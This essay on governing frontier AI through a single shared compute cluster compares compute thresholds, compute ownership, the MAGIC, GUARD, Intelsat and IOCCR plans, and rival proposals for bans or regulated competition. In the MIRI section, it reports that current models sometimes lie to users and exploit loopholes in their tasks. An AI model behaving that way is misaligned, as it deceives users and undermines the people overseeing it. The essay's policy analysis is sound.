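# A single shared cluster for frontier AI research: feasibility, enforcement and timing

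## Computing power, training thresholds and shared clusters

An exclusive cluster is a jointly governed computing facility, at one site or a few, that is the only place where anyone may train an AI model above a set size. Several proposals for governing advanced AI depend on one. Under these proposals, companies would stop racing separately to build the most capable systems, and governments would jointly oversee that work in one place. No exclusive cluster exists as of December 2026. Whether one could work depends in large part on physical matters, such as how much computing it takes to build a model and who owns the chips.

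### Training, inference and the size of a run

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or "weights". During training, chips pass huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjust the parameters until the model does its tasks well. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Both use compute, which means both the computing work and the hardware that does it. Training needs far more hardware at once than inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that a single running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

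The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Four quantities multiply to give it:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak rate that they achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

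The European Commission (2025) included this hardware-based method in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's worked examples, a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. (A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.) Since 370,000 hours is about 1.33 billion seconds, each chip must have performed about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The H100's peak at the 16-bit precision common in training is roughly twice that, so utilisation was about half. The developer could have reached the same total with 370 chips in six weeks or 3,700 chips in four days. A rule written in FLOP therefore applies to a slow run on few chips as well as a fast run on many.

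Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the machines. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives the stated total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector who can use both methods can check one declared number against another. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) caution that complex model designs make such estimates harder and that the methods still need standardising.

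In an exclusive-cluster scheme, the training limit is the number of FLOP above which a run is banned outside the cluster. Existing law has milder thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then takes on extra duties but may still carry out the run. The largest training run on public record, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to the research group Epoch AI, or fifty times the EU figure.

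Because data centres mix chips of different makes, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because actual performance depends on the job. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Tennessee, would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. If all of that hardware worked on one training run at the rate in the Commission's example, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours and match Grok 4's training compute in eleven days. These are best-case times, since training runs seldom use a whole site.

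FLOP totals are also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, rises as methods improve. Developers can also use more compute at inference, by having a model generate many candidate answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole in training thresholds, because it can deliver frontier capability with no additional training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on single large runs would leave most such experiments legal outside the cluster. This would spare ordinary research, but it would also let outsiders keep improving the methods that weaken a fixed limit.

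### Why compute looks governable

Most arguments for controlling AI through its hardware go back to Sastry and colleagues, who argue that the other ingredients are hard to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once someone has published them, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models are also hard to control, because a thief can steal the weights, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has released them. Each copy needs so little hardware that regulators who wait until deployment will not find every one. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on use need to be combined with rules on development, and that compute is the most practical place to apply the rules on development.

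The paper gives four reasons, one of which is that large-scale training is detectable. When it appeared, in February 2024, the biggest AI supercomputers drew dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and had cost about $35 billion. Such sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that by September 2026 the group had used satellite images and building permits to map 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Although more than half remains unmapped, that is a lot for outsiders with no power to inspect anything, and an agency with legal powers ought to find more.

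Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a data centre's outward appearance does not reveal which models developers train there, and that finding out would require owners to monitor and report their customers' work. They identify distributed training, in which developers train one model on hardware spread over several sites, as a threat to detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment, in which frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

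Unlike a published algorithm, compute is also excludable, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it.

Any scheme with a training limit relies heavily on the third property, quantifiability. Inspectors can count a site's chips, look up their specifications and calculate the largest run the site could complete in a given time, without seeing any of its software. How much this helps depends on the limit. At the rate in the Commission's example, a thousand H100s would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months, so a limit at that level would require inspectors to track quite modest facilities. A limit the size of Grok 4's training run would let them concentrate on sites fifty times larger, assuming the same eight months.

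Finally, few suppliers make the hardware. At the time of the paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Chip design has since become less concentrated. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Controls that relied on Nvidia's cooperation would now miss many chips, but the manufacturing bottleneck does not depend on who designs them.

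These are reasons to think control is feasible, but they don't establish that it would be wise. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable. They describe a joint "AI megaproject" as one of twelve mechanisms, and they list concentration of power as a risk of governing compute.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where states have shared the cost of very large machines since 1954. "CERN for AI" is now the usual shorthand for a shared AI facility, and people use it very loosely. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the label and finds no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three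 existing projects that use the name, according to a reply posted under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay against the idea. The proposals fall into three groups according to how they treat everybody outside the facility, which is what matters for judging an exclusive cluster.

Some want a shared research resource, with publicly funded computers and perhaps staff for scientists who cannot afford their own. Announcing a programme of AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success. A Commission spokeswoman later called the reference to CERN symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. In October 2026 Stefania Bonaldi of Italy's Democratic Party proposed a public European research centre costing €700 million to €1 billion a year at first, in Il Riformista's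 *CERN per l’IA, Bonaldi*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes another such resource, an "AI Safety Project" modelled partly on CERN. It would give safety researchers computing resources and access to advanced models, and leave companies free to carry on their own work.

Others want a joint project that competes with the leading companies. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), puts the cost of its proposed project at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* adds a shareholder system that would pay dividends from commercial models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allies that would pool money for frontier training runs, as an alternative to a project run by one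 company or one state. Such a project would add another competitor. It might win or change how the others behave, but it would have no authority to stop them.

*We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* presents the MAGIC proposal, under which the shared facility would be the world's only one for advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* for merging frontier efforts into a single highly secure project. He points out that "CERN for AI" can mean replacing the existing developers or working alongside them.

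CERN is a poor precedent for replacing other laboratories, because it never had the power to forbid particle accelerators elsewhere, and the United States ran a rival one at Fermilab for decades. It does show that states can jointly fund and run an expensive machine, which is relevant to building a cluster but not to the ban. European enthusiasm for a "CERN for AI" does not imply support for exclusivity either. According to the reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, almost nobody explicitly argues for the version that would pause outside work and merge the companies. This is one opponent's impression, but it fits the European proposals above, none of which would close a private laboratory.

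### Who holds frontier compute in late 2026

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone owned about a quarter.

A ban on training outside the shared cluster would have to bind both the owners of chips and the companies that use them, since these can be different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. The estimates below, from Epoch AI, are in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and cover research, training and inference together.

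| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
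| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own sites |

The medians add up to about 6 million, well under half of the world's stock. The rest serves other developers, cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses. These totals are already out of date. One supplier shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, and customers keep changing which sites they use. For example, Anthropic now rents all of SpaceXAI's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

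As of November 2026, Colossus 2 was the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of its capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. Every owner named in Epoch AI's list of large sites is a company. At its projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 amounts to about a twentieth of the chips sold by the end of 2025. An international body that took over a site of that size would have a frontier-scale machine, but nearly all of the world's AI compute would remain elsewhere.

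The time needed to set up the facility also counts against the plan. Governments would have to negotiate it and then build it, which includes the "time to power" (the wait between requesting an electricity supply and receiving it). Meanwhile, the frontier keeps growing, and any fixed capability gets cheaper to reach as algorithmic efficiency and price-performance (the computing power a dollar of hardware buys) improve.

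## The case for a single exclusive cluster

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the plainest proposal for an exclusive cluster. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue against plans that would have inspectors test a model only after training. They think this is too late, because a model may improve quickly during training and nobody understands these systems well enough to predict their abilities. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one. To act earlier with AI, an authority would have to watch each large training run continuously and be able to abort it. They conclude that all of the most advanced training should happen in one facility and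 be banned everywhere else in the world.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow from the objection. Inspectors could monitor and stop a run in a private data centre, and the paper itself proposes close government monitoring of some large runs outside MAGIC. The case for a monopoly also requires the claim that competing developers will not go slowly enough even under inspection.

### How MAGIC would work

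Hausenloy and colleagues give MAGIC four features: it would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure and collective.

Exclusivity would rest on two thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP. Developers training above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would need oversight from the country where the run takes place, including strict reporting and regular audits. Runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP for the Horizon Threshold and gives no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

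This was a strict limit even in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months before the proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times the proposed limit. Grok 4's training run was 500 times the limit. At the rate in the European Commission's worked example, a thousand H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 24 days. A government that adopted the limit today would therefore ban a good deal of commercial training well behind the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues also expected MAGIC to lower the limit over time, as methods improved.

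To enforce the ban, member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs and check on one another. The paper says this would need no new monitoring inside each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That may hold for developers that rent most of their hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is less convincing for Meta, which owns its chips, and for Google DeepMind, which uses its parent company's. For the longer term, the paper also proposes chip tracking and export controls against countries that stay out or break the rules.

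Because MAGIC would focus on safety, its staff would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. They would move slowly on to more capable models if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. They also say the research could backfire. If MAGIC's researchers found how to get the same performance from a much smaller model and the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

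The paper borrows its security measures from nuclear weapons work. Sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks, and staff would pass strict background checks and work in separate compartments. They would also sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison and agree not to work on similar projects after they left. The paper suggests putting the site in a neutral country like Singapore. As evidence that large projects can keep secrets, it cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside that project passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow.

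MAGIC would be collective through a treaty that any country could join, perhaps with the United States and China leading. It would begin with narrow AI systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and members would share the results. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later, if researchers judged those systems safe enough. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that openness conflicts with secrecy, so they propose including as many countries as possible in the ban but few people in the most sensitive research.

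The paper also allows for looser arrangements than one sealed site. In some versions, MAGIC would run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power for remote use, whose operators would monitor how much people used and for what. Safety researchers outside MAGIC would work on basic problems such as interpreting a model's internal workings. Because MAGIC's sensitive systems would have no outside connection, the bank would presumably need separate machines.

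Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting all safety research in one institution could slow it down, and that researchers who can work remotely don't need to move to one place. As a fallback, they suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore some variety of approach, but they accept that it would make security and control harder.

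Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether such a regime is politically feasible and what laws and detailed rules would enforce the ban. They sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries impose national bans that later become the basis for a treaty. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario and say it could coexist with other bodies, such as an international auditor. The paper mainly describes the regime they want and offers little evidence that governments could establish it.

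### How later plans changed the design

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two other proposals from the same period that would restrict the shared laboratory as well as everybody else. Tolga Bilge's "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of MAGIC's limit, but nobody, including the lab, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That ceiling is slightly above GPT-4's training compute and a twentieth of Grok 4's. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of risk instead of compute limits. A joint lab would handle systems beyond a "tolerable" risk, and no one could build systems of "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed. Hausenloy and colleagues set no fixed ceiling for MAGIC's own work, but MAGIC would have to prove safety before scaling up.

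*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti, Bilge and two colleagues, makes the shared project secondary to a ban. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, AI vastly more powerful than humans, for 20 years. Phase 1 would create international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until Phase 2 to work out the science needed to build transformative AI under human control.

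The shared project, called GUARD, belongs to Phase 1 of the plan. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how the plan would fare in China, calls GUARD a "global alignment project" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The essay suggests that a role in GUARD could be one of the incentives for countries to join. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, quotes the plan on its Phase 1 executive board. Major member states and supranational organisations would hold permanent seats with vetoes, and other members would be elected.

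Miotti, who also co-wrote the MAGIC paper, gives the shared project little prominence in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an October 2024 interview. Asked what international structure is needed, Miotti describes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would monitor stocks of compute and check that countries license their developers. By February 2026 Miotti was calling for a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. At least one of MAGIC's three authors had therefore shifted emphasis from building advanced AI in one place towards not building it.

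*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a plan called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation. The plan's purpose is to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, before anyone else. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and says many of the details are surely wrong.

The proposed founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and very large companies could buy in later, but the companies would get no vote. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought presumes the United States would not agree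 to it.

Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries "in good standing" 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block these. To guard against an American takeover, the plan also includes kill switches and divides the model weights among the founders.

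Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would allow a member to train above 10²⁷ FLOP with the organisation's approval if inspectors could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and twice Grok 4's training compute, so no training run on public record would have needed approval.

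Intelsat for AGI would hire one or more existing companies to do the development, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI, but considers earlier AGI an acceptable downside if the developers have enough of a lead to slow down at the dangerous moments. Based on current trends, it also expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much, let alone $10 trillion, on one project.

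Another 2026 plan would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would gather most frontier compute into a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres and perhaps merging them over time. This would include hardware for inference as well as training, so the plan would affect everyday use of AI more than the others. States would run the organisation's models for approved purposes on hardware it tracks, and their compute quotas could eventually reflect population and need. The plan models the IOCCR's early structure on the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive could act quickly without waiting for every government. As a check, a large enough minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could shut down compute remotely even if the organisation objected.

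| Plan | Members | Sites | Ban outside the project | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Any country that signs, ideally led by the US and China | One, or a network of fewer than ten labs | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Build, but only after proof of safety |
| GUARD, in *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Treaty members, with vetoes for the major ones | One joint project | Superintelligence, for 20 years | Delay, with shared research |
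| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine founders, with others able to buy in | Several, half of the compute in the US | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Build first, with room to slow down |
| IOCCR (2026) | Open to all states | A few, starting from existing centres | Advanced AI research above an adjustable limit | Build safely and supervise use |

All of these plans involve legal control over who may develop the most advanced AI, but none of them needs a single building. Even MAGIC has its fallback, and Intelsat for AGI would spread its machines across several countries so that no one country could easily seize them all.

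### From monopoly to safety

The usual argument for that control starts with competition. Safer systems are likely to take longer to build and to perform less well, at least at first. Hausenloy and colleagues call this disadvantage a "safety tax" and expect a competitive market to favour developers who avoid it. Miotti similarly argues in the interview that a government that limits its own developers while others rush ahead will start to doubt the point of its rules and relax them. If only one project may build frontier models, it can accept slower development and weaker performance without losing to a competitor.

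The monopoly works only if it includes everybody who could compete. The MAGIC paper can assume that it does because it sets politics aside. Forethought takes politics into account and can't make that assumption. In its comparison of options, it says that an international project led by democracies is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Without China, Intelsat for AGI might end the race between American companies but intensify the one between the United States and China. Forethought therefore proposes making it tolerable to stay out. Non-members that kept to the training limit and did not attack members would be in good standing, and would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would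 lose all trade in AI.

The argument also assumes that the dangerous race is a race to train models, which the IOCCR plan disputes. Even if every state had equally capable models, those that used them most aggressively to automate their industries and armed forces would pull ahead, and the rest would feel pressure to follow. This is why the plan covers inference. If it is right about the problem, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would leave much of the competition in place. But the plan proposes an international body to supervise how states use AI from day to day, which is a far bigger job than running a laboratory.

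Supporters want to end the race mainly because that would make a pause possible. A company that stops because its newest model looks dangerous can expect its rivals to carry on, but a monopoly could stop without being overtaken straight away. Forethought considers the ability to stop very valuable, even if only for some months, during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI capabilities rise extremely fast.

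How long a pause could last depends on the project's lead and on how quickly outsiders improve. Suppose the project has trained a model with ten times as much compute as anyone else, and better methods make outsiders' compute three times as effective each year. If the project then pauses, outsiders catch up in about two years. With a threefold lead, the project would have one year. Outsiders would catch up sooner if they also evaded the limit and used more chips. This is the reason for the very large training runs in Forethought's proposal. MAGIC would rely on the ban alone, since its researchers would start from existing capabilities and add to them slowly.

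Someone also has to recognise when to pause, and some of the MAGIC paper's own evidence suggests that its design would make this harder. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, to show how unpredictable AI models are, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. A sealed laboratory would not have a million users, so its staff would have to rely on tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

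MAGIC would put the burden of proof on the builders, so work would stop whenever safety was in doubt. This avoids having to spot the danger in time. Taken literally, though, the rule would hold MAGIC at about GPT-4's level until somebody found a way to prove that such a model is safe, and nobody knows how long that would take. MAGIC is meant to build advanced AI, but in practice it could work much like the 20-year delay in *A Narrow Path*. The ban outside MAGIC would then have to hold for the whole of that time, with no growing lead to fall back on.

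Supporters also expect a monopoly to be easier to protect from theft, especially of model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights unless a government helps them. An intergovernmental project would have that help from the beginning and fewer places to guard.

But governments could also help private companies with security, so the argument depends heavily on the benefit of having fewer sites. That benefit seems real for buildings and networks but is more doubtful for people. Forethought expects an international project to be more secure than private companies, but says the number of countries involved could make it less secure than a project run by the US government alone. A shared facility would also be a more valuable target, since one successful theft could give the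 thief the world's most advanced models.

Benefit-sharing is partly about fairness. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that poorer countries have little influence over today's AI companies and may suffer some of the worst harm from their products. Sharing also gives countries a practical reason to respect the ban, because they get medicines or income from the project. This only works if the project produces valuable things that it can safely release, and if its most powerful members keep their promises once they have the technology. A long pause would make the first condition harder to meet. MAGIC's early work on narrow scientific systems would help, since members could receive some benefits before anyone built a more general model.

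Neither security nor benefit-sharing strictly requires a ban on training outside the cluster. For example, the US-led partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could have armed guards and pay dividends while competing with private companies. The main reasons for exclusivity are to reduce racing and to make pausing easier, and both assume that no serious competitor stays outside.

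Supporters of these plans acknowledge that a monopoly over such a powerful technology could itself be dangerous. Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations when it compares an international project with well-regulated private development. It still tentatively prefers the international project, partly because private competition would leave less time to deal with risks, and it thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single democracy. The IOCCR plan argues that power would concentrate anyway, as companies with the most compute outcompeted or absorbed the rest, and that it is better for this to happen under rules that let many states intervene. Someone who expects private competition to leave several strong developers, each able to check the others, has much less reason to accept a monopoly.

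## The case for a ban, for several projects, or for an open shared facility

People reject the exclusive cluster for nearly opposite reasons. Some favor a ban because they think even a single laboratory might build a system that nobody can control. Others prefer several projects because they fear a monopoly more than a race between developers. Still others like the idea of shared machines but see no need to stop anyone from training models outside the facility.

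### A ban with no exempt laboratory

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. MAGIC has the same upper limit, so a private company would face much the same ban under either plan. Unlike MAGIC, MIRI's plan would not allow an international laboratory to exceed that limit.

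People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would also restrict research into algorithms that lead towards superintelligence. This would close a gap in plans that limit only single large training runs, though governments would have to police what scientists study.

The argument against an exempt laboratory starts with training, which sets a model's weights automatically. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why the model did something, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers try to prevent this. They conclude that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align much more capable systems.

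*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares a joint project to a team of alchemists, who are no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist working alone. If this comparison is right, it doesn't matter who runs the laboratory. The article also says, as the cluster's supporters do, that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else. It then raises the question of what harm one laboratory could do once that ban was in force.

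Their answer is mostly about institutions. The managers of such a laboratory might come to see approving research as their job. They would have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades while their own scientists promised a cure for cancer. The authors cite two disasters from 1986. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three postponements.

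Two famous disasters are too few to show how often institutions give in to this kind of pressure, and the authors admit they know less about bureaucracies than about machine intelligence. Still, MAGIC seems unusually exposed to it, because its staff would be the only people in the world allowed to do the work and its members would be waiting for medicines and profits.

Exempting the shared laboratory also makes the limit harder to defend. If training slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP is safe, governments will ask why they can't do it for their own hospitals or armies. If it isn't safe, the laboratory shouldn't do it either. Voters would probably accept a ban that applies to everyone more easily than one that exempts an international body in Singapore.

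*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that leaves out the exempt consortium, although Miotti co-wrote the MAGIC paper the same year. It would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. This is stricter than MIRI's plan, which leaves existing models in use. Countries that signed would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was well over the limit.

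The draft falls slightly short of a pure ban because it provides for an international agency to research highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The treaty doesn't specify whether the agency could train models above the limit while gathering that evidence. If so, the treaty would contain something very like MAGIC; otherwise, the evidence would have to come from theory and smaller models.

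Supporters of the cluster can raise the same problem with any ban that is meant to end. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved the critical alignment problems, and the book says humanity should eventually build AI smarter than people, though it suggests first finding ways to make adult humans more intelligent. Someone will then have to build the first such system, and it seems better to do that in a supervised laboratory than in a resumed race. A ban might also collapse early, for instance after a change of government. Developers could then use years of accumulated chips and ideas at once, whereas a slow-moving cluster would already have made some of the same progress under supervision.

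Supporters can also reply that safety researchers need models to study. Before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they had little resembling a general-purpose model to experiment on, and much of their work was theoretical. This argument has weakened since 2023, because a halt today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4 that they still don't understand. But they couldn't check whether a method that works on those models also works on the next generation, which is the main thing anyone would need to know before lifting the ban.

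A ban is a simpler rule, but its advocates can't claim it would be much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, accepts that some countries might refuse and that a ban would need strict enforcement. Exempting a facility at a declared site would not change enforcement much, since any large run elsewhere would still be a violation.

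Much therefore depends on how hard alignment is. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Anyone who shares that view should reject the exemption. A review on the law and security site Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, arguing that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

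Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts give, would be unacceptable. But that figure is for future AI advances in general, most of which now come from competing companies. It is a good reason to stop developing AI as we do now, but weaker evidence about the risk from a laboratory that has no rivals and can pause for years. Such a laboratory ought to be safer, although nobody knows by how much.

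The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, took an intermediate position in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready for it. Setting a date like this makes the question of who builds the first system more pressing.

### Several developers under regulation

Someone who worries mainly about human misuse of AI may find a single laboratory alarming even if its models are perfectly obedient, because whoever controlled it would have systems that nobody else could match. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military work, which might make a coup easier. He also doubts that democratic oversight would survive inside a secret government project. During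 the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Competition limits this power in ways that are hard to reproduce with rules. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to a rival that sells something similar. A monopoly has no rival to lose customers to, so it could restrict everybody else's access. Its founders could promise to sell access widely, but they or their successors could drop the promise once the project became powerful.

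Rivals also employ many of the people best able to detect wrongdoing. If someone inside a laboratory secretly trained a model to favour one politician or general while it appeared to serve the public, experts at other laboratories with comparable models might notice. If one project had hired most of those experts, fewer people outside could check its work.

Centralising development also has more ordinary disadvantages. Forethought lists reduced innovation as one, compared with regulated private companies. Several laboratories can try different approaches to safety, examine one another's models and publish research to show that they are responsible. Competition can therefore improve safety, at least where customers or regulators can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, but it gives companies much less reason to deal with dangers that only appear in future models.

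Merging Western companies might not ease the race with China either. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, speeding up, or trying harder to steal the project's models. A project as large as the companies it replaced might have just as many staff and buildings to guard, and an attacker might strike earlier, before the defences were complete.

Bostrom proposes "open global investment" as an alternative to government ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom hopes rivals who own part of a project will have less reason to race against or sabotage it. The plan also relies on property and company law, which Bostrom thinks may prove sturdier than a new institution that governments create for AGI.

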